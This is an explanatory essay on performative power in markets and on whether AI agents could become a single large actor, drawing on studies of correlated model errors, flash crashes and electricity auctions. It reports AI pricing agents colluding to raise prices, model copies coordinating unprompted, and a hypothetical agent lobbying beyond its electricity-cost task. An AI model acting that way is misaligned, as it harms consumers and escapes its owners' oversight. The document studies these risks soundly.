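N is the number of people the system acts on, and the sum runs over each person u. z(u) is what the person does now, z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action f, and dist is the size of the difference between the two. E is the average over chance. Performative power is therefore the largest average change in behaviour the firm could cause. The investigator chooses which people, behaviour and actions to count, and does not need to define a market or know the firm's costs.

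The name comes from "performative" predictions, which change what they predict. The economist Oskar Morgenstern worried in 1928 that a widely read economic forecast would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives traffic forecasts as a modern example, since drivers who hear that a road is clear will fill it.

An actor can have an effect without aiming for it. For example, a hypothetical video site predicts how many minutes each viewer will watch and recommends videos to match. Viewers then watch for 20 minutes plus half the prediction, so if the site predicts 30 minutes, they watch 35. The engineers retrain the system on this result, so it predicts 35, and viewers watch 37.5. With repeated retraining, both the prediction and the viewing time settle at 40 minutes. Viewing has risen by 5 minutes, although the engineers only wanted accurate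 predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this point stable because the engineers then have no reason in the data to change the system.

If the site earned money for each minute watched, its managers could instead make recommendations as if they expected viewers to watch for 60 minutes, and viewers would watch for 50. Hardt and colleagues call this steering, as opposed to learning, which takes behaviour as given.

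Suppose viewing is now at 40 minutes and the site can act on any prediction from 0 to 60. Its performative power is 20 minutes, because the action with the largest effect, predicting 0, would cut viewing to 20 minutes. No site paid by the minute would do that. Performative power measures the most a firm could do, whatever its aims. Hardt and colleagues likewise warn that power and harm are different.

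Low performative power makes steering pointless. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that only learns does nearly as well as one that steers perfectly:

loss from learning ≤ loss from the best steering + 4 × L × P

L is the most that the firm's loss can change when behaviour shifts by one unit. If P is half a minute and L is $2 per minute, steering can improve the result by at most $4 per viewer. If P is zero, the two methods are equally good, and the firm is like a price taker, who gains nothing by trying to influence the market.

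### Two firms can be enough

Competition can reduce performative power to zero, even with only two firms. For example, two identical lenders might each approve applicants above a certain credit score. Applicants can spend effort or money to raise their scores, and they go to the lender with the lower cutoff. If both lenders set a higher cutoff than they need to break even, either can lower its cutoff slightly and win every applicant. Both end up at the lowest cutoff that does not lose money. A lender that then raises its cutoff loses its applicants to the other and changes nobody's score.

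Hardt and colleagues prove a version of this argument. It resembles a standard result in economics, that two sellers of the same product can undercut each other until neither has any power over the price. Their result assumes that applicants compare both lenders and switch freely, and it leaves out actions that lose money. A lender with large reserves could lower its bar below the break-even point and change many applicants' behaviour, so the conclusion of zero power is too optimistic for companies that can run at a loss for years.

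When one firm serves everyone, its power depends on how much better its service is than the alternatives. Users will not spend more on meeting the firm's demands than they gain by choosing it over the next best service. If its service is worth $100 to a user and the next best is worth $98, that user will spend at most $2 on meeting its demands. If competing firms act together, their combined power equals that of a monopoly, which matters for groups of AI agents that behave alike.

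### Measuring it in online search

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power with an experiment on Google and Bing. They wrote a browser extension that took about 40 milliseconds to rearrange search results before the page appeared. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid the advertisements and shopping boxes. It recorded the position of each click but not what people searched for.

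Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers supplied 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99 per cent of them on Google. Google's first result received 43 per cent of clicks in its normal place and 24 per cent when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, which implies that Google's performative power over that result is at least 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

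Google's usual first result was clicked more often at the top than either of the other two was when the extension put it there, so people were responding to how useful the results were as well as to their position. The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted by email, so they may not resemble the public. But the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a move of two places.

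Google used its position in one market, search, to steer customers in another, price comparison. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google had pushed rival comparison sites down its search results and given its own service, Google Shopping, a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate how many customers this could involve. They suppose that a rival site gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, and that 70 per cent of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. In the experiment, the first result lost 66 per cent of its clicks when it moved down one place and the page also showed advertisements and a shopping box. They assume a loss a fifth smaller on average across the two places:

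0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

On these assumptions Google could redirect about 30 per cent of the rival's visitors. This estimate is less certain than the basic result because the 66 per cent figure comes from searches that produced a shopping box, about 3 per cent of the total, and includes the effect of ordinary advertisements. With the box alone the loss was 53 per cent, which lowers the estimate to about 24 per cent, still a serious loss for a small company.

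### Side effects and steering

A large actor can change another market as an unintended side effect, or it can steer that market by choosing an action at least partly because of its effect there. To tell the two apart, the analyst can ask whether the actor would behave differently if it had no stake in the other market. If it would cause the same change anyway, the change is a side effect.

In the two-market equations from the corn and wheat example, b is the first market's effect on the second, and a is the second's effect on the first. For an actor that operates only in the first market, b determines the side effects, while a determines whether the actor would gain by steering the second market.

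Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its electricity bill as low as possible, an aim that seems to lie entirely inside the electricity market. Each $1 fall in the price of gas takes 50 cents off the price of a megawatt-hour of electricity, so a is 0.5. If the company buys 10,000 megawatt-hours a year, a $1 fall in the gas price saves it $5,000 a year, and no action that could move the gas price costs that little. If it buys 10 million, the saving is $5 million a year. Helping to pay for a new pipeline, or lobbying for one, could then be worthwhile, so the same aim could lead the agent to act outside the electricity market.

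Size gives an actor the power to move other markets and increases the reward for doing so. But an actor steers another market only if moving it furthers the actor's objective and the actor can plan for this. The planning need not be deliberate. A company that tests a thousand versions of its web page and keeps the most profitable one may end up steering its customers without anyone working out why that version makes more money.

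| Case | Change in another market | Gain to the actor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | Hurricane bonds fell by 20 per cent | None, since it owned some | Side effect |
| AI companies buying memory chips | Small computers became dearer | None that is obvious | Side effect |
| Employers with shared owners (Azar and Vives's model) | Lower wages at other firms | Higher profits for the same shareholders | Steering |
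| Google's shopping box | Rival sites lost visitors | More visitors for its own service | Steering |

An actor large enough to move prices will usually disturb the markets linked to its own, but its size alone does not show that it will deliberately steer them. To show that, an analyst has to identify a gain from steering and some way for the actor to pursue it. The gain must also outweigh the drawbacks, including the risk that an exchange or a court will step in, as the silver exchanges did against the Hunts.

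An analyst who finds no steering today may still find it later. Side effects tend to grow gradually with the actor's purchases, but steering can begin the day a company buys a business in the second market, since the company may have had the power to move that market for years without a reason to use it. A forecast based on past behaviour will miss the change.

Steering may be present when an action loses money in its own market and makes sense only with a gain elsewhere, as with the copper purchase or the generators' discount to the smelter. A change in conduct soon after the actor or its owners acquire a stake in another market is also evidence of it. Neither is conclusive, because a company may sell at a loss simply to win new customers, and some outside reason may lead it both to buy a business and to change its conduct.

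## Judging whether AI systems make up a large actor

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model like the one behind ChatGPT, that can search, order and pay for things with little supervision. Most agents spend small sums for one owner, so each looks like a price taker. But AI agents could end the separation between markets if one system came to control a large share of a market, or if many agents made similar choices because they run on copies of the same model. Fast, cheap trading could also tie markets together even if no trader is large.

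### One system with a large share

In September 2026 a single provider accounted for 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use, according to figures Kohli cites in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026). Among businesses that pay for direct access to models, three providers received 88 per cent of the spending. These shares are far above the 13 per cent of electricity that made the Tiwai Point smelter a large actor, but they measure where people send their questions and do not show that the providers decide what those people buy.

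A provider gains influence over a market when people let its system choose for them. The share of sales it could redirect is roughly

share of purchases that people delegate × provider's share of the agents × fraction of choices it can change

If shoppers delegate 10 per cent of their purchases, the provider runs 80 per cent of the agents, and a change in its ranking alters half of those agents' choices, the provider can move 4 per cent of sales from one seller to another. If shoppers delegate only 1 per cent, it can move 0.4 per cent. This is a simple estimate of the provider's performative power, and the share of purchases that shoppers delegate matters most to it.

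### When buyers' mistakes cancel out

Suppose instead that no provider steers anything, and each agent tries to buy what its owner wants but sometimes gets it wrong because people cannot describe their wishes completely. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, set out when such mistakes do not distort market prices. The market must be large enough that each buyer has little effect on prices, and the mistakes must be independent of one another and average zero. An owner may still receive the wrong shoes, but the price of shoes continues to reflect what people want.

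Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard averaging formula that shows how much independence matters. For N agents whose errors have a typical size σ and an average pairwise correlation ρ, it gives

typical error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

Suppose 10,000 agents each typically buy 10 per cent too much or too little. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the average error is 10 per cent divided by 100, or 0.1 per cent. If ρ is 0.25, the average error is 5 per cent, the same as for four independent agents. It would still be 5 per cent with a million agents, because the shared part of the error never cancels.

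The effect on the price also depends on the agents' share of the market. The table applies the price-impact formula to the two average errors, with both elasticities set to 0.5.

| Share of purchases that AI agents decide | Typical price error, independent mistakes | Typical price error, correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 0.005% | 0.26% |
| 20% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 0.05% | 2.5% |

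The other conditions can fail separately. If one agent placed 30 per cent of all orders, its 10 per cent error would shift demand by 3 per cent, even if the other agents' errors were independent. If every agent leaned 2 per cent towards one marketplace, the average error would be 2 per cent no matter how many agents there were. Hadfield and Koh mention this possibility, along with the risk of outsiders manipulating the agents' choices.

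### How alike the models are

Researchers have measured the similarity of language models in several ways, and most have found a lot of it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

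In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues let 20 firms each pick a model at random to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent.

Copies of one model also often fail to avoid each other's choices. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name, for example, a city or a letter of the alphabet. When pairs were rewarded for giving the same answer, two copies of a model matched 72 per cent of the time and two people 31 per cent. When pairs were rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still matched 27 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for people. Buyers who would do better to avoid a crowded shop are in this second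 situation. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did, but their results still differed from people's.

Ross and colleagues measured how similarly seven models traded in 64 market situations, after removing the part of each response explained by the gap between an asset's price and its value. The remaining behaviour was similar enough that averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of its variance, reducing the typical error by about 30 per cent. More capable models were more similar to each other, and sharing a provider made no significant difference.

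*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a more extreme figure for copies of a single model. The correlation between their errors was 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent.

Some of that correlation comes from hard questions, which unrelated forecasters would also tend to get wrong together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess similarity can almost vanish if the analyst changes the definition of independence or the set of models and questions. Shared errors affect prices whatever their cause, because they don't cancel out. But people make shared errors too, so finding out what AI adds requires comparing the agents with the buyers they replace, which few of these studies do.

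Agents can also coordinate by communicating. In 2026, for example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that copies of one model had coordinated without anyone telling them to.

### AI agents as traders and customers

Similar choices can improve a market if they are right. Ross and colleagues simulated trading in one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models and the rest bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as the models' share increased. When all the traders were models, the average gap between the price and the true value was between 1.3 and 2.1.

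The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary in every round, telling it that the asset was worth 25 to 30 per cent less than the official estimate and advising it to trade on the lower figure. The models pushed the price away from the true value, and at full participation the average gap was five to seven times the baseline. The experiment shows how the failure works, but it doesn't measure how often it would happen, because real news is rarely so unanimous.

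Hansen and Lee (2025), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found less copying among AI traders than among people. They used AI models to repeat an experiment in which 32 finance professionals each received a private clue about an asset and watched the others trade. The professionals followed their own clue in 46 to 51 per cent of decisions, and the models did so in 61 to 97 per cent. The professionals ignored their clue in favour of the trading history about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 9 per cent for the models.

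The finding is compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because the experiments test different things. Hansen and Lee gave each model its own clue, so a model that relied on that clue acted independently. If agents get their clues from the same news and interpret them with the same model, they can all make the same trade without copying anyone.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 AI agents that each had one load a day to send with one of 20 lorry companies. On the first day, agents built on OpenAI's models sent 34 to 38 of the 50 requests to the same company, although an average company could carry only about three loads. Agents built on Anthropic's and Google's models also chose that company more often than any other. Prices and capacity limits corrected much of this crowding.

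A company that received twice as many tons as it could carry raised its price by 10 per cent the next day, and the loads it rejected went to the agents' second and third choices. Over 30 days, demand spread out, and companies with no customer ratings began to get work. Showing the agents each company's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains, while mixing models from three developers had no clear effect. Concentration also rose in a comparison market where all the shippers used one simple scoring rule, so this kind of crowding doesn't require a language model.

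The evidence closest to a field experiment comes from the stock market. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares trading in 2,340 American shares during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. Trading volume among individual investors fell by 5.6 per cent during outages. Shares also moved together less. The strongest common factor explained 11.4 per cent of the variation in returns across the market during outages, against 17.0 per cent normally, and market-wide volatility was 27.5 per cent lower.

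This is the best evidence so far that a shared AI adviser can link the prices of many shares. But a 5.6 per cent drop in one group's trading is a small cause for such a large change in volatility, and there were only 21 outages, so the result needs repeating. The data did not include individual accounts or what people asked ChatGPT. People placed these trades, so the study concerns a shared source of advice, not AI agents that trade on their own.

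### AI agents that set prices

AI agents can also act as one large seller if they avoid undercutting one another. Companies have begun to give AI systems some control of prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic let its Claude model set prices in a small real shop, and that Delta Air Lines announced that it uses generative AI for some domestic fares. In the paper's experiments, agents built on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices without knowing the demand for their product. The table gives their average price relative to the competitive level. The researchers told patient sellers to maximise profit over a long period.

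| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient seller, one told to seek immediate profit | 10% |
| One seller with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient sellers, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Five copies of one model with the same instructions came close to competing normally, so running on the same model is not enough to make a group of sellers act like a monopoly. The number of sellers and their owners' instructions both matter.

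*Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a pilot with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, in which two sellers faced a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.93. The researchers counted the sellers as colluding when both charged between $1.70 and about $2.32. This happened in three of five markets, and prices in the other two were even higher. The researchers then ran each colluding market for ten more periods, once with the same sellers and once with a fresh copy of the model replacing one of them. With the same sellers, both prices stayed in the range in all 30 periods. With a fresh copy, they did so in only 9 of 30, because the copy opened above the monopoly price, so the replacement ended the collusion without lowering prices. Five markets are too few to estimate how common this is.

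In other experiments, the agents' prices were bad for sellers too. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studies markets where both buyers and sellers post offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, but often earned less overall. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that such auctions reach the competitive price less reliably with AI agents than with people, and notes that collusion is only one possible reason. High prices in a market full of AI sellers are therefore not enough to show that the sellers are acting together.

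### Fast and cheap trading

Two markets can become closely linked without large or similar traders if more people find it worthwhile to trade between them. Suppose the same machine part sells at the same price in two cities, and finding, ordering and shipping it from one to the other costs 2 per cent of that price. If the price then rises by 1 per cent in one city, the price in the other does not change, because nobody can profit from the gap. If AI agents cut that cost to 0.5 per cent, traders buy in the cheaper city and raise its price until the gap is down to 0.5 per cent.

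Faster trading similarly shortens the time for which an analyst can study a market alone. Suppose that a $1 rise in one market eventually raises the price in a related one by 50 cents, and that traders close a tenth of the remaining gap each day. After a day the second price has risen by only 5 cents, so a forecast for tomorrow can ignore the link. If software instead closes a tenth of the gap each minute, nearly all of the 50 cents arrives within an hour. The eventual effect is the same, but a forecast for tomorrow now has to include it.

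Faster trading usually helps prices reflect information, but it is dangerous when selling is sudden. Automated trading probably worsened the Flash Crash of May 2010, which Hadfield and Koh say wiped out about $1 trillion within 15 minutes. The automated dealers could not take on as much risk as traditional ones, so they could not absorb the selling.

Kohli's simulation separates the effect of shared opinions from the effect of fast, automatic rules. Each client has an AI adviser that trades 20 shares, and many advisers follow rules that sell when volatility rises or when the client has lost a certain amount. By Kohli's formula, the advisers' opinions are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. This assumes that clients' personal circumstances account for 40 per cent of the variation in the advice. If they accounted for 90 per cent, the opinions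 would be equivalent to those of about 12 independent investors.

Yet the largest market-wide losses in the simulation came from automatic selling and did not depend on how many companies supplied the models. Differences of opinion mostly moved money between shares. Advisers that checked risk every day produced extreme losses 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as advisers with the same opinions that reviewed each client every 21 trading days. Varying the selling rules, spreading trades over several days and pausing trading when too many advisers sold at once cut these extreme losses by 63 per cent.

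On these assumptions, advisers with 10 per cent of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. That estimate depends on the model, in which Kohli, an independent researcher, assumed both the square-root rule for price impact and the way advisers move money between shares. The distinction between opinions and rules still seems sound. Portfolio insurance, a set of formulas that sold shares as prices fell, governed $60 billion to $90 billion in October 1987, and the crash that month showed the same problem.

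Much automated trading does not use a language model while it runs. *AIDA* (2026) combines records of 5,868 AI service failures with cryptocurrency trades by bots, including some that profit by placing their orders just before and after someone else's. On one network, Base, operators created 24 per cent fewer new bots in the hours when OpenAI's services were down, with a margin of error from 1 to 41 per cent. The bots already in use kept trading as usual. AI makes bots easier to write, but profits still depend on speed and privileged access. In this market, then, AI appears to add traders without making any of them large.

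### How much AI agents buy and sell now

Few available figures measure spending that an agent decides on its own.

- In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors that Kohli cites, 62 per cent used AI tools for investment decisions and 22 per cent used them to help with decisions about their whole portfolio. The survey does not say how many let the tool place orders.
- He's outages suggest that, in 2023 and 2024, about one-twentieth of individual investors' trading volume depended on ChatGPT being available. Those investors are only part of the stock market.
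- *AIDA* counts about 5 million trades by 8,516 bot addresses on the Ethereum network. Most such bots run fixed code, and the count does not separate out those that use a language model to decide.
- Ezaki and colleagues date the first commercial agents that automate the search for freight carriers to 2026.

AI agents therefore probably decide only a very small share of all spending without a person's approval. In the earlier table, even strongly correlated mistakes moved the price by only 0.05 per cent at a 1 per cent share of purchases. Companies spend much more on data centres, but people make those decisions.

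### The case that AI agents will stay small

Competition among developers makes it unlikely that one system will soon control most of the world's purchases, since a company that dislikes one model's choices can buy another. It gives less reason to rule out many systems making similar choices, because capable models from different companies tend to produce similar outputs.

Owners provide a second limit. An agent spends its owner's money, and the owner can set a budget, require approval or switch the agent off. Two agents on the same model will buy different things if one works for a hospital and the other for a bakery. But budgets limit each agent separately. If 100,000 owners each allow $500 and all their agents spend it on the same product on the same afternoon, the orders total $50 million without any agent exceeding its budget.

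The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect physical, legal and organisational bottlenecks to slow AI's spread. They think AI will change the economy only as fast as companies, regulators and workers can change how they operate. With electricity, those changes took decades. Hadfield and Koh describe one legal bottleneck. Courts and contracts depend on knowing who the parties are, and there is not yet a registration system that would make someone accountable for what AI agents agree to.

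Bottlenecks also limit the gains from full automation. If an industry makes up a share x of the economy and nothing else can replace the remaining industries, automating it completely multiplies output by at most

1 ÷ (1 − x)

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* applies this to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the economy, and gets a gain of about 2 per cent. If office and other mental work makes up 30 per cent, automating all of it could add at most a little over 40 per cent.

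The bottleneck argument is persuasive about total output and how quickly robots could replace builders or nurses. It is less persuasive about whether markets stay separate, because an actor can move prices without producing anything. The Hunt brothers needed only money and futures contracts to do so. Physical bottlenecks can even increase an actor's effect on prices, because a given purchase moves the price a lot when supply cannot expand, as with memory chips. The argument is therefore weakest for finance and online shopping, where an agent can act without waiting for anyone to build something.

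### The case that they will become large

Hadfield and Koh start from the old question of why one big firm does not produce everything. The usual answers are that managers can absorb only so much information, workers may shirk, and departments may fail to cooperate. AI agents may have fewer of these problems, since they can pass information to each other almost instantly and share what one agent learns with all the others. A company run largely by agents might therefore keep growing past the size at which a human-run company would stop.

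Such a company could also expand into unrelated industries. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms hold various skills and can merge or split. As AI makes it cheaper to keep different skills in one firm, and as different markets come to need the same skills, the economy shifts abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones active across many industries. Studying one market would then mean studying only part of each firm. Hadfield and Koh offer this as a possibility, and note that large firms need not have market power or harm consumers.

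Windows on Theory argues that if the number of new AI workers in the United States began at 100,000 a year and doubled annually, the total would pass 200 million after a decade, more than the present workforce of about 160 million. If each also became able to do more kinds of work, the change would come sooner. The author calls the numbers rough. They assume that companies will use every available AI worker, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

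The most pessimistic theory comes from Ely and Szentes. In their model, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves, and buyers cannot perfectly tell normal machines from ones that copy themselves faster. The fast copiers take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. The model takes Kulveit's doubts about today's economic models to an extreme, but no current AI agent earns income and spends it on copying itself this way.

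The arguments that AI systems make up a large actor are mostly about the future, while the arguments against rely heavily on present facts. The main disagreement is over how fast people will hand decisions to AI agents, and there is little data on that so far.

### Measurements that would settle it

An analyst can watch for these signs in any particular market.

- **The share of purchases that agents decide, counted by model.** Counting by owner would hide similar behaviour. With a correlation of 0.25 and 10 per cent errors, mistakes move the price by about 1 per cent once agents decide 18 per cent of purchases, if both elasticities are 0.5. In a market as tight as PJM's auction without its cap, about 4 per cent is enough.
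- **The correlation of agents' orders.** Researchers could give the same shopping tasks to agents on one model, to agents on several models and to people. If the agents' errors are no more alike than the people's, the switch to AI adds little risk of this kind.
- **What happens when a model fails or changes.** Outages and updates arrive for reasons that usually have nothing to do with the market. If sales move from one seller to another on the day of an update, or prices change whenever one provider is down, that provider's system has become large in that market, whatever its official share.
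- **How quickly price changes spread.** If a shock in one market used to reach a related one in a month and now does so within an hour, an analyst can no longer ignore the link in short-term forecasts. This sign can appear when no agent, and no group of similar agents, is large.
- **Which decisions people still approve.** An agent that suggests a purchase gives its owner a chance to catch a mistake. The other measures matter more once that step disappears, or once people approve nearly everything without looking.

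## Keeping a market separate by design

If AI agents tie together markets that used to be separate, governments and exchanges could try to use rules to separate them again. Exchanges already limit how much one trader may hold, and they stop trading when prices move too fast. American officials are trying to isolate data centres' demand for electricity, and AI researchers have proposed separate markets for AI agents. Each of these measures weakens one link between a large actor and everyone else but leaves others in place.

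### Limits on trading positions

A position limit caps how many contracts one trader may hold, which limits s, the actor's share in the price-impact formula. If both elasticities are 0.5, a buyer with 40 per cent of demand lowers the price by about 50 per cent when it stops buying, while a buyer with 5 per cent lowers it by about 5 per cent.

A limit also makes it less profitable to move the market price. The copper trader described earlier made about $400,000 by buying $20 million of copper to raise the price on which its contracts paid out. If a limit cut both its contracts and its purchases to a tenth of their size, the price would rise by only 0.1 per cent and the profit would be about $4,000, a hundredth as much.

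Position limits also restrict traders who need a large position for ordinary reasons. A mining company that wants to fix the price of next year's output may have to leave some of it exposed to price changes. A limit imposed late can also do damage by removing buyers from a market that has come to depend on them, as happened in silver in 1980.

Position limits usually apply to one trader on one exchange, so they can miss positions held elsewhere and the combined effect of traders making similar trades. The Hunt brothers held physical silver as well as futures, so a cap on futures covered only part of their position. The firms that copied Long-Term Capital Management could each have stayed under a reasonable limit while their combined trades caused the harm. A limit on AI agents would have the same weakness if regulators counted positions by owner and many owners used copies of one model.

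### The flash crash of May 2010

A position limit also doesn't limit how fast a trader buys or sells, which was the main problem on 6 May 2010. That afternoon a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and trades on an electronic exchange run by CME Group.

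The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares. Share prices were already falling on worries about European debt, and buyers had been withdrawing. Waiting orders to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. The fund used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it sold.

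| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up. The futures price falls by about 3 per cent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls by another 1.7 per cent. |
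| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the futures price soon begins to recover. |
| About 2:45 to 3:00 | Many dealers in shares stop trading. Some shares change hands for a penny and others for $100,000. |
| 3:08 | The futures price is almost back to where it was before the drop. |

The program sold more when volume rose, as if higher volume meant more buyers. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, it would sell 3,600, although nobody new wanted to hold any. The same fund had once made a sale at least as large by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes for the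 program on 6 May.

Size alone would not have predicted the fall. About 2.4 million E-minis traded on an average day that week, so 75,000 was about 3 per cent of a day's volume. Even on the generous assumption that the index typically moves by 2 per cent in a day, the square-root rule gives an impact of about 0.35 per cent, whereas the price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

The fall spread to shares because some traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares at the same time. This normally keeps the two prices in line, but that day it carried the selling from one market to the other. Dealers' systems then paused automatically, and many dealers withdrew. Those required to keep quoting prices posted stub quotes, offers so far from the market price, such as a penny, that they never expected anyone to accept them. Orders to sell at the best available price were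 filled at these quotes when no other bids remained. After the close, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

### What the studies found

For *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the records of more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that week. (Kyle's 1985 model of price impact appears earlier.) They identified 16 high-frequency accounts and found that these traded in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. This was part of the difficulty, because these accounts and the slower dealers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. In the 2014 version of the study, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding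 to trade ahead of others.

Researchers still disagree about the fund's role in the crash. By the pause, its program had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the net sales by long-term sellers. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argues that the fund never sent orders designed to trade immediately. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the fund's trading, found that half of its orders were of that type. Other researchers found signs that trading was abnormal hours before the crash. The sale probably set off the crash in a market that was already fragile.

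### How far the pause helped

The E-mini exchange had software to stop cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a given level. Each stop order that takes effect can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. When the software detected that such orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, it stopped all trades for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price.

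So a halt weakens the link that depends on speed. It gives slower buyers time to arrive without changing how much anyone wants to sell. The timing suggests that the halt worked. IFM (2011), a study from a futures-industry institute, notes that the pause began exactly when the contract hit its low for the day. According to Duffy (2010), who testified to the Senate on the exchange's behalf, trading reopened at 1,056.75 and reached 1,097 within three minutes. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so an end to its sales cannot have caused the recovery.

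CME Group also compared the futures market with the stock market, which had no such pause and kept falling steeply after the futures price had stopped falling. The exchange had an interest in praising its own software, and one afternoon is not enough to show that buyers would have stayed away without it. But the comparison also shows that a halt can fail because it protects only the market that has it, and traders who cannot sell there may sell elsewhere.

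The SEC and the exchanges responded by pausing trading in individual shares whose prices move too far, starting with those in the S&P 500. CME Group (2010) also called for an end to stub quotes and for fixed standards on cancelling trades. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that a joint advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well, but warned that it could be too short after major news.

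A trading pause helps when a price has fallen because buyers are slow to respond. If the price fell because investors learned that the asset is worth less, it will fall again when trading resumes, and people who need cash cannot sell in the meantime. A pause would not reduce the effect of data centres on PJM's capacity price, because their demand lasts for years.

### Separate auctions for data centres

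PJM's customers all buy capacity in one auction, so demand from data centres raises the price for everyone. Buying the scarce capacity separately weakens this link. Suppose 100 units of capacity are needed, 87 for existing customers and 13 for data centres. Existing power stations will supply 95 units at $100 each, but new ones need $500 per unit.

| Arrangement | Existing customers pay | Data centres pay |
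|---|---|---|
| One auction with one price | $43,500 | $6,500 |
| Five new units bought separately, with the cost spread over everyone | $10,440 | $1,560 |
| Five new units bought separately, at the data centres' expense | $8,700 | $3,300 |

Most of the saving comes from no longer paying old power stations $500 for capacity that they would sell for $100. The argument over who pays for the new stations is about a much smaller sum, $1,740. But high payments to all stations are meant to attract new ones. Once special contracts exist, a developer who was about to build anyway has a reason to wait for a contract, and the main auction loses that supply.

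On 16 January 2026 the White House and the 13 governors in PJM's region asked for a separate auction of this kind by September, with data centres paying the full cost. In the summer PJM proposed to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) a one-time purchase of about 6,800 megawatts, the amount by which its July auction fell short. Sellers would have until June 2032 to start supplying power, under contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, an article in an energy newsletter, estimates that this would cost at most about $20.8 billion over 15 years, before subtracting what the new plants would earn in the regular auctions.

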